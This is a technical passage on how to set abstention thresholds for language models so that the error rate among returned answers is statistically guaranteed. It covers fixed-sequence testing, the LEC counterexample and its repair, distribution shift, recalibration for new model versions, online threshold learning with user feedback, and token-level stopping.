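*Learn then Test*, a general method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, treats the choice of a setting as a series of statistical tests. In fixed-sequence testing, the user lists the thresholds in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and tests them in that order. Each test can use the full δ. The procedure stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed.

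The proof only has to bound the chance that one threshold passes, the first on the list whose true FDR is above ε. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so it can return a threshold whose true FDR is above ε only if this one passes. The user fixed the list before seeing the data, so this threshold does not depend on the data, and it passes with probability at most δ. The proof does not require the FDR to rise steadily along the list.

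The next table applies the procedure to the data from the earlier binary search example, again with ε and δ at 0.05. It assumes that the user had listed four thresholds, which turned out to accept the numbers of answers shown.

| Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Most errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0 | 2 | pass |
| 166 | 1 | 3 | pass |
| 187 | 3 | 4 | pass |
| 250 | 10 | 6 | fail, stop |

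The procedure returns the threshold that accepts 187 answers. The binary search used only a tenth of δ, so it rejected this threshold and returned one that accepts 166.

The weakness of fixed-sequence testing is that it depends on the first threshold. If the first 125 answers had included three errors, the procedure would have stopped there and the system would have answered nothing, even if the next hundred answers had all been correct. A very strict first threshold is especially risky because it may accept fewer than 59 answers, which is too few to pass the test even with no errors.

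Starting from several points reduces this risk. The user might choose three starting thresholds and give each a third of δ. Each sequence of tests runs until its first failure, and the system uses the most lenient threshold that passed in any of them. Each sequence certifies a bad threshold with probability at most δ/3, so the probability that any of them does is at most δ. However, a threshold then needs 80 error-free answers instead of 59.

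COIN's selection rule, which Badshah and colleagues also use for a judge without web search, is close to fixed-sequence testing. It accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold also passes. If the user fixes the list of thresholds in advance, including the first, this requirement justifies using the full δ at each step. That justification no longer holds if the rule instead takes the most lenient threshold whose bound is at most ε, even when a stricter one fails.

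The list can also contain settings other than thresholds. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model for its confidence, tell it how many points it gets for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and give it a few principles about truthfulness and evidence. In their main setup, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it beats declining only when p is above 0.7.

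A model with well-calibrated confidence that followed these payoffs would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of questions and got 35.5% of those answers wrong. The payoffs therefore influence when the model answers but do not guarantee an error rate. To get a guarantee, a user could list several payoffs for "I don't know" from highest to lowest, run the model on the calibration questions with each, and test the payoffs in that order. Unlike changing a threshold, trying a new payoff requires running the model again.

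### Choosing among a million pairs

A search over two thresholds has many more chances to find a misleading bound than a search over one. Badshah and colleagues study a judge that searches the web when unsure. They prove the binomial bound only for a fixed pair of thresholds, but their algorithm applies it, with the full δ, to every pair of uncertainty values in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration cases, there can be a million pairs, and the proof doesn't cover the pair that the algorithm selects.

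Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that the search tests many pairs of thresholds, and they report a conservative variant that divides δ by the number of pairs. With a million pairs and δ = 0.05, each bound is allowed a failure probability of 0.00000005, so at a 20% target a pair needs 76 error-free verdicts instead of 14.

The correction also matters with larger counts. In the earlier example, the system accepted 750 verdicts, of which 110 were wrong. The table compares ways to choose the pair of thresholds.

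| How the user chooses the pair | Failure probability per bound | Bound on the FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Best of a million pairs, no correction | 0.05 | 17.0%, but not proved for the chosen pair |
| Best of a million pairs, with correction | 0.00000005 | 22.5% |
| Best of 100 pairs fixed in advance | 0.0005 | 19.3% |
| Search on half of the cases, one test on the rest | 0.05 | 18.0% |

The full correction would make this pair miss a 20% target that the uncorrected bound meets. The correction is more cautious than necessary, because neighboring pairs accept almost the same verdicts and so their error rates tend to be misleadingly low at the same time. A grid of 100 pairs avoids most of the increase in the bound. In the last row, the second half of the cases is assumed to show the same error rate, with 55 errors among 375 accepted verdicts. In practice the rate would usually be a little higher,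 since the search picked the pair for its good results on the first half.

The paper's tests of a smaller δ give some idea of how the correction would affect the number of accepted verdicts. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on HotpotQA, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the share of accepted verdicts from 49% to 37% at a 15% target, and from 74% to 69% at a 20% target. On TriviaQA, the system accepted every verdict at the 20% target with either δ. The full correction lowers δ much further, but the bound rises slowly as δ shrinks.

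In the main experiments, which used the uncorrected search, the average FDR was at or below the target for all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. This suggests that any excess over the target is small, but it is a weak test of a guarantee that should hold for 95% of calibration sets. The reported spread across splits is one to two percentage points. With an average of 18% and a standard deviation of two points, about one split in six would exceed a 20% target. Some of those splits would exceed it only because of chance in the test questions, so the average and spread don't show how often the true FDR was above the target.

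### Where Linear Expectation Constraints fail

Wang and colleagues claim that the average guarantee of LEC (Linear Expectation Constraints) holds for finite samples whenever the calibration and new questions are exchangeable. They present this as a less cautious alternative to confidence bounds, which have to allow for unlucky samples.

The method rewrites the target so that it no longer contains a ratio. Let W be 1 if an answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let R be 1 if the system returns it and 0 if it declines. If the system answers any questions at all, then

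average of W × R / average of R ≤ ε

is the same condition as

average of (W − ε) × R ≤ 0.

The left side is the running tally divided by the number of questions. Like SCOPE, LEC picks the most lenient threshold at which the calibration tally is −1 or less.

The rewriting is exact, but applying the result from the calibration questions to a new question introduces an error. Before the algorithm sets the threshold, a new question is statistically no different from the calibration questions. Setting the threshold makes them different, because the algorithm chooses it to give a good tally on the calibration questions alone. Theory for losses that only rise or only fall as the threshold increases could account for this difference, but it doesn't apply here because the tally can do both.

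Three of LEC's seven authors, including its first author, later published a counterexample. In it, Wang and colleagues use an uncertainty score spread evenly between 0 and 1. A low score means more confidence, so the system returns answers at or below the threshold. Whether an answer is right depends only on its score:

| Uncertainty score | Share of questions | Answers in this range | FDR with the threshold at the top of the range |
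|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | all right | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | all wrong | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | all right | 16.7% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | all wrong | 50% |

The target is 20% and the calibration set has 25 answers. Thresholds up to 0.125 meet the target, as do thresholds between 0.5 and 0.625.

LEC can go wrong when the calibration set is lucky. Suppose three answers fall in the first range, none in the second, 12 in the third and 10 in the fourth. The first 15 answers are all correct, which brings the tally to −3. LEC can then add two wrong answers before the tally rises above −1, so it places the threshold at the second answer in the last range, around 0.67. The observed error rate is 2 in 17, or 12%, but the true FDR at that threshold is about 26%. A typical calibration set contains two or three answers from the second range, and the tally may then never reach −1, in which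 case the system declines everything. These refusals don't offset the errors from lucky sets, because the FDR is calculated only over returned answers.

Wang and colleagues summed over all 3,276 ways to divide 25 answers among the four ranges, using exact fractions. LEC finds a threshold in 46% of calibration sets and answers 26% of questions overall, with an average FDR of 20.8%. A separate simulation of 500,000 calibration sets gave an FDR between 20.5% and 21.1%. The excess over the target FDR is therefore not due to rounding or sampling error.

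They explain the excess by imagining a threshold fitted to 26 answers, the 25 calibration answers and the new one. The average tally per question for that threshold is −0.0227, which they call the reserve. The real algorithm fits the threshold without the new answer, which raises the average by 0.0248 to +0.0021, when it should be zero or less. Dividing by the selection efficiency of 0.26 gives the excess of 0.8 percentage points. The same excess in the tally would therefore produce a larger percentage-point excess in a system that answered fewer questions.

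The counterexample disproves LEC's general guarantee but is weak evidence of how large the error usually is. Wang and colleagues chose it after examining 33 combinations of score pattern and sample size, and few real sets of scores would place a block of wrong answers so cleanly between two blocks of right ones. They also ran LEC on CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and TriviaQA with four Qwen models and five targets. The error rate, pooled over 100 random splits, exceeded the target in 21 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and target. In four of these, all on TriviaQA, the whole 95% interval was above the target. At the 20% target, however, the largest excess was only 0.23 percentage points.

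Because SCOPE chooses its threshold in the same way, the counterexample applies to it as well, if its scores follow the same pattern.

### Expanding from a safe threshold

The repair that Wang and colleagues propose begins with a threshold that is clearly safe and allows only a limited search beyond it. It divides the labelled answers into separate groups and works as follows:

1. Use one group to choose a list of candidate thresholds. The experiments used 20.
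2. Use a second group to find candidates that meet the target with room to spare, and choose one as the anchor. The room to spare is the margin η, a lower bound on selection efficiency × (ε − FDR).
3. Calculate from η how many answers beyond the anchor the search may consider. Call this number h.
4. Use a third group to compute the tally at the anchor and at each of the next h scores. Choose the most lenient of these thresholds with a tally of zero or less, or decline every question if there is none.

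For example, an anchor that returns half of all answers with an FDR of 4% has a margin of 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08 at a 20% target. With n calibration answers in the third group, the number of extra scores must satisfy, apart from a tiny correction in large samples,

(1 − ε) × h ≤ (n + 1) × η.

If n is 999, then h can be at most 100. The formula allows for the worst case, in which every answer between the anchor and the final threshold is wrong. A new answer falls among the next h scores with probability at most h/(n + 1), and if it does, it adds at most 1 − ε to the tally. The anchor's margin offsets this, so the average stays at zero or below even though the algorithm fitted the final threshold to the calibration answers. Wang and colleagues call this version SC-D. Another version, SC-S, measures how far the threshold can move when one answer is left out, and usually allows a shorter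 search.

The table shows some of the results at the 20% target. Each cell gives the selection efficiency and then the error rate among returned answers.

| Questions and model | LEC | Anchor alone | SC-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96%, 16.0% wrong | 67.3%, 5.4% wrong | 77.5%, 7.8% wrong |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 94.7%, 20.0% wrong | 54.3%, 7.1% wrong | 60.7%, 8.8% wrong |
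| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8%, 10.4% wrong | 80.6%, 4.1% wrong | 92.8%, 7.8% wrong |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% wrong | 37.2%, 9.9% wrong | 39.0%, 10.4% wrong |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 39.2%, 19.9% wrong | 23.2%, 9.1% wrong | 23.3%, 9.1% wrong |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% wrong | 0.4%, 12.2% wrong | 0.4%, 12.2% wrong |

SC-D adds a useful number of answers on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge but almost none on TriviaQA. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, an anchor passed in only 2 of the 100 splits, and SC-S could not certify a search there for any of the four models. The scores separate right from wrong answers about as well on TriviaQA (AUC 0.79 to 0.84) as on CommonsenseQA (0.80 to 0.85). Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that poor ranking alone doesn't explain the failures. The certified margins on TriviaQA were much smaller.

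Part of the loss on the easier questions comes from the choice of anchor. With Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, 16% of answers are wrong when the system answers nearly everything, so it can meet a 20% target while declining very few questions. SC-D declined over a fifth of them because the main setup chooses the anchor with the largest margin, which is usually strict. When the researchers chose the most lenient anchor that passed, SC-D answered 99.97% of the questions and got 16.0% of those wrong.

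For this model in the main setup, 23.4% of the answers SC-D added beyond the anchor were wrong, which is above the target. The system's overall error rate stayed well below the target because the anchor's answers were so accurate. A user who wants each new group of answers to meet the target would have to test that group separately.

With the repair, the margin certified in step 2 is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is correct, the FDR is at most ε on average over the calibration sets used in step 4, but a particular set may still produce a system with an FDR above ε. The repair also needs more labels than LEC. In the experiments, it used 35% of the data to certify the anchor and another 25% to set the final threshold, while LEC used only the 25%.

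Wang and colleagues also compared SC-D with *Learn then Test*, which gives a high-probability guarantee for the threshold the user deploys. *Learn then Test* returned more answers in 51 of the 60 combinations of questions, model and target, the same number in three and fewer in six. A user who calibrates once therefore has a strong reason to test thresholds directly, which usually gave more answers as well as the stronger guarantee.

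## What happens when the questions or the model change after calibration?

The guarantees for a threshold set on calibration data assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Each kind of question must be as common later as it was in calibration, and the model must do as well on it as it did then. The model, its settings and the scoring function must also stay the same. Users can't tell from the calibration data whether these conditions will hold in the future.

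### A change in the mix of topics

Suppose a system receives everyday questions and specialist ones, and the user accepts an FDR of 10%. At the chosen threshold, the system returns 80% of its everyday answers, and 5% of those are wrong. It returns 50% of its specialist answers, and 30% of those are wrong. The table gives the results for three mixes of 1,000 questions each.

| Everyday questions | Specialist questions | Answers returned | Wrong among them | FDR |
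|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 740 | 62 | 8.4% |
| 500 | 500 | 650 | 95 | 14.6% |
| 200 | 800 | 560 | 128 | 22.9% |

If the calibration set has the mix in the first row, the threshold meets the target. In the other two rows, the threshold and the model's accuracy on each topic are the same, but the FDR exceeds the target. On average, an everyday question lowers the running tally by 0.04 and a specialist question raises it by 0.10, so the FDR exceeds 10% once specialist questions make up more than 29% of questions.

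Selection efficiency also falls, from 74% to 65% and then 56%. A user can track it without labels, and a sudden change is a good reason to check the system. But steady efficiency is only weak evidence that the FDR hasn't risen. If specialist answers passed the threshold as often as everyday ones, efficiency would stay at 80% in all three rows while the FDR rose.

Researchers have studied such changes in classifiers for longer. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, note that most earlier work on selective classification assumed the same distribution at deployment as in training. They distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels are still on the classifier's list, as in the example above. In what they call a label shift, the correct label is not on the list, so any prediction is wrong,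 as when a classifier with labels only for cats and dogs is given a picture of a horse.

Liang and colleagues argue that adding a detector to reject unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because even a perfect detector would let through the classifier's mistakes on familiar ones. They instead calculate risk and coverage on the shifted data, and propose two scores based on the classifier's raw outputs. They found these scores more reliable than existing ones under moderate shifts. But a better score doesn't restore the guarantee if the user set the threshold on the old data.

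The correct answers can change too. If a sprinter breaks a world record after calibration, the model may keep naming the previous holder, with the same high score as before. This answer will pass the threshold, and an old calibration set would still label it correct.

Terven and colleagues' selector for language models, described earlier, exceeded its error limit by more than ten percentage points when it was calibrated on TriviaQA and then used on NQ-Open.

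### Errors within a group

The error rate can exceed the target for some users even if nothing changes. In the first row of the table, the overall FDR is 8.4%, but 30 of the 100 specialist answers are wrong. Someone who asks only specialist questions faces three times the error rate that the operator accepted.

The operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. The overall FDR is an average of the groups' FDRs, weighted by how many answers each group gets, so if every group meets the target, the overall FDR still meets it when the mix of groups changes. Separate thresholds don't protect against a new group or a change within an existing group.

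Calibrating each group separately requires more labels. At ε = δ = 0.05, one fixed threshold requires 59 error-free answers. For ten groups to meet the target together, each gets a tenth of δ and requires 104 error-free answers, or 1,040 in total. The system also has to identify a question's group before it applies the threshold.

### Recalibrating for a new model version

The labels and scores in a calibration set describe one model's answers, so only the questions and reference answers can be reused for a new model. The new model has to answer the questions, and its answers need new labels and scores.

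Skipping this step is risky even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose the old model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 500 of its answers pass the threshold. If 40 of those are wrong, the FDR is 8%. The new version gets only 200 questions wrong, but nearly all its answers get high scores, so 950 pass the same threshold. If 175 of those are wrong, the FDR is 18%. A new prompt, a different way of choosing tokens or a new entailment model can also raise the FDR, because each can change the answers or their scores.

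Checking an old threshold takes fewer labels than finding a new one. The old threshold doesn't depend on the new labels, so the user can run a single test on it. At ε = δ = 0.05, 59 returned answers to randomly chosen current questions are enough if all are right. A user who plans to search for a new threshold if the check fails should give each step half of δ, which raises the number of answers needed for the check from 59 to 72.

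Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEMON* that monitors trained on one model's internal states normally work only for that model. If the score comes from such a monitor, a new model requires new labels to retrain the monitor as well as to set the threshold.

### Adjusting the threshold while the system runs

Instead of recalibrating from time to time, a system can adjust its threshold after every question. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, give an algorithm for this called ExAUL. Two of the three also worked on the original selective generation method. ExAUL needs no calibration set and makes no assumption about where the questions come from. It works as follows:

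1. A question arrives. An adversary may have chosen it after seeing all the earlier questions and responses.
2. The system draws one of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1 at random. The chance of drawing each threshold is proportional to its weight, and all the weights start out equal.
3. The model answers. The system shows the answer if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise says "I don't know".
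4. If the user sees an answer, they mark it right or wrong, for example with a thumbs up or down. They don't supply the correct answer.
5. The algorithm calculates a loss for every threshold that would have led to the same decision, and lowers the weights of those thresholds to match.

The adversary knows the past but not the random draw in step 2. The system draws a threshold at random because an adversary could predict its choice if it always used the threshold with the highest weight.

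Showing a right answer has a loss of 0, showing a wrong one λ/(1 + λ), and declining (1 + λε)/(1 + λ). In the experiments, λ is the square root of the planned number of questions, T. With 30,000 questions and a target ε of 10%, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.994 and declining has a loss of 0.105. These losses are close to those in Chow's reject option with a refusal penalty of about ε.

Step 5 uses the fact that one user's verdict applies to many thresholds. If the system shows an answer with a score of 0.6, every threshold up to 0.6 would have shown it too, so all of them get the same loss. Lee, Jung and Park call this feedback unlocking. Each of these thresholds gets a new weight:

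new weight = old weight × exp( −η × loss / (γ + P) ).

Here P is the total probability of the thresholds that would have led to the same decision. Dividing by it makes up for the rounds in which the system made the opposite decision and these thresholds got no update. The learning rate η is √(ln 1,000 / T), and γ, which keeps the fraction from becoming too large, is half of η.

Suppose the first answer scores 0.6. If the system shows it and the user marks it wrong, the 600 thresholds up to 0.6 each lose about 2.5% of their weight, and stricter thresholds become more likely. If the user marks it right, the loss is 0, so no weight changes. If the system declines, the 400 thresholds above 0.6 each lose about 0.4% of their weight. The system therefore becomes more lenient only through the small penalty for declining.

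### Why declining teaches the system so little

When the system declines, nobody sees the answer or can check whether it was correct. The loss for declining is the same either way, and the algorithm could have calculated it in advance. Evaluating more lenient thresholds would require knowing whether the withheld answer was correct.

A system that has become too strict can get stuck, because it has to show some of the answers it would withhold to get evidence that they are good. Drawing thresholds at random helps, because a lenient threshold occasionally lets some of those answers through.

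A system can learn from declining if it then receives the correct answer. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), studies this case. In their example, a small device either classifies an input itself or abstains and passes it to an accurate model on a server. The device receives the correct label only when it abstains, so their algorithm sometimes abstains to obtain one. It does so with probability p whenever the classifiers that have made no known mistakes disagree. Over 10,000 inputs, p = 0.01 adds at most about 100 abstentions on average. A higher p identifies bad classifiers sooner but adds more abstentions.

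An operator could combine the two kinds of feedback. A person who handles the questions that the system declines can also check the model's withheld answers against their own. If users mark the answers they are shown, the algorithm would then get feedback on every answer.

### What the online guarantee promises

With probability at least 1 − δ, the same running tally is at most a constant times √T after T questions. The upper bound on the tally per question therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever questions the adversary asks.

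The proof compares the system with the best single threshold in hindsight. The regret is the difference between their total losses. One threshold declines every question and has a tally of zero, so the lowest tally of any threshold is zero or less. If the regret is small, the system's tally can't be far above zero. Feedback unlocking keeps the regret small. Without it, the main term in the regret bound would be about 22 times as large for 1,000 thresholds.

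The online guarantee applies to all answers up to question T, whereas a PAC guarantee applies to future answers from one fixed threshold. The δ in the online guarantee bounds the probability of failure due to unlucky random draws by the system, rather than an unlucky calibration set. The online guarantee also allows the FDR to exceed ε by a margin that shrinks as T grows.

That margin can be large. With a 10% target, δ = 0.05 and 70% of questions answered, the formula gives an upper limit on the FDR of 20.5% after 30,000 questions and 11.8% after a million. With a few thousand questions, it gives an operator almost no assurance.

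The guarantee is also weak if the system rarely answers. Suppose it shows 20 answers out of 30,000 and five are wrong. The tally is only 3, which is small relative to 30,000, but the FDR is 25%. This kind of failure occurred in the experiments on Natural Questions, where 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers shared the highest self-consistency score and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold could separate the wrong answers in this group from the correct ones, so for targets below 14.8% the system moved towards declining everything, and the few answers it showed had an FDR above the target.

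At looser targets, the loss tends to make the system stricter than necessary. With a 10% target and 30,000 questions, if higher scores mean fewer errors, the threshold with the lowest total loss returns an answer only when its chance of being wrong is below about 10.6%. Keeping the overall FDR at 10% would allow some riskier answers.

The method could also handle two scores, though Lee, Jung and Park tested only single thresholds. For any question, each pair of thresholds leads to either showing the answer or declining, so one verdict again applies to every pair that would have led to the same decision. Going from 1,000 thresholds to a million pairs would raise the main term of the bound by only 41%.

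### Results on changing questions

The experiments used GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly with self-consistency as the score. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, simulated the user and graded the answers. Its grades matched human labels on 91.7% of about 4,300 earlier answers. The table gives the FDR after 30,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with a target of 20%.

| Method | Thresholds updated after each question | FDR, GPT-5.4 | FDR, Llama-3.1-8B |
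|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | none | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Same algorithm without unlocking | only the one drawn | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | all that would have decided the same way | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Full feedback | all | 16.6% | 17.2% |

The FDR exceeded the target without unlocking but met it with unlocking. Full feedback, which an operator could get by also checking the declined answers, lowered the FDR further.

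Real users make mistakes when they mark answers. When Lee, Jung and Park flipped up to 10% of the verdicts, the FDR was at most 0.8 percentage points above the target. When they flipped 20%, it was up to 2.9 points above.

In another test, they mixed Natural Questions with the easier TriviaQA in different proportions, over 60,000 questions and with a 10% target. Either the mix stayed the same throughout, or all the TriviaQA questions came first.

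| Model and order | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, steady mix | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, steady mix | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4, TriviaQA first | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA first | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The overall FDR rises with the share of harder questions, as in the invented example at the start, even though the threshold could adapt here. The FDR was about 16% to 21% on Natural Questions and 5% to 7% on TriviaQA in every mix. In the first column, the system meets its overall target even though well over 10% of its answers to Natural Questions are wrong.

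Lee, Jung and Park attribute the pattern to the difficulty of the questions, not to a failure of the algorithm. The results are consistent with the guarantee, which allows an excess of at least five percentage points for a run of this length. But an operator who set a target of 10% and got 13.8% after 60,000 questions could reasonably be disappointed.

When the questions switched suddenly from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, with a 10% FDR target, ExAUL controlled its FDR, while the FDR of the version without unlocking rose sharply. When the questions switched to medical exams, ExAUL declined more often and its FDR stayed close to the target.

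Two further tests used simulated users. In one, GPT-5.4-mini played the user and asked about a series of encyclopedia passages, moving to a new one after at most ten questions. After 15,000 questions, the FDR was about 11%, against a target of 10%. It was 19% for a system that always answered.

In the other, GPT-5.4-mini acted as an adversary. It saw which answers the system had shown or declined, and picked questions to cause as many errors as possible. It first asked only hard questions, which made the system decline more and lowered the FDR. It then mixed hard and easy questions, but the FDR stayed below the 20% target. This adversary was weaker than the one in the theory because it didn't know the algorithm or the scores.

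### Stopping partway through an answer

ExAUL adapts the threshold but not the score. Bar-Shalom and colleagues try to make a learned score work on models it wasn't trained on. Their small network, LEMON, takes as input a language model's token probabilities and its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. LEMON ignores each attention pattern's position within a layer, because similar patterns appear in different places in different models.

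A token-level form of selective generation uses LEMON's confidence score. LEMON rates the text as the model writes, once every eight tokens in these experiments. The first time LEMON's confidence falls below a threshold, the model stops, and the user gets only the text before the suspect part.

Coverage here is the average share of each response that the user gets, and risk is the share of the delivered text that is hallucinated. Suppose the model writes two responses of 100 tokens each. The user gets all of the first, which includes five hallucinated tokens, and the first 40 tokens of the second, none of which are hallucinated. Coverage is 70%, and risk is 5/140, or 3.6%.

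The test covered summarizing news articles, answering questions from supplied passages, and describing businesses from structured records. Any content that the source didn't support counted as a hallucination. For each of six models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, the researchers trained LEMON on the other five and tested it on the one left out.

The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. The two versions of LEMON averaged 8.9% and 9.1%, compared with 12.3% for a score based on token probabilities alone. LEMON had the lowest figure in 17 of the 18 model-task combinations.

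The size of the gain varied widely. For Llama-2-13B answering questions, the better version of LEMON reached 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for token probabilities. In this case, stopping responses early while still delivering 90% of the text cut the hallucination rate by more than 43%, and users still got 73% of responses in full. For Qwen2.5-7B describing businesses, one version of LEMON scored 18.3% and the other 20.0%, compared with 19.4% for token probabilities.

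For three of the six models, another language model labeled the hallucinations, and in a check of 90 responses it often flagged content that the source supported. The six models are several generations old. A user can't apply LEMON to a commercial model that doesn't expose its attention maps.

The results measure how well LEMON ranks pieces of text from a new model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues vary the threshold to draw each curve rather than setting it to meet an error target. A threshold of 0.7 could give a risk of 2% on one model and 10% on another, even if LEMON ranked the text equally well on both. A user could therefore skip training a new score for a new model but would still need labelled answers from that model to set the threshold.

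Long responses also make the threshold harder to choose, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. If 2% of sound eight-token pieces fall below the threshold, independently of each other, the system cuts short 18% of sound 80-token responses and 64% of sound 400-token ones.
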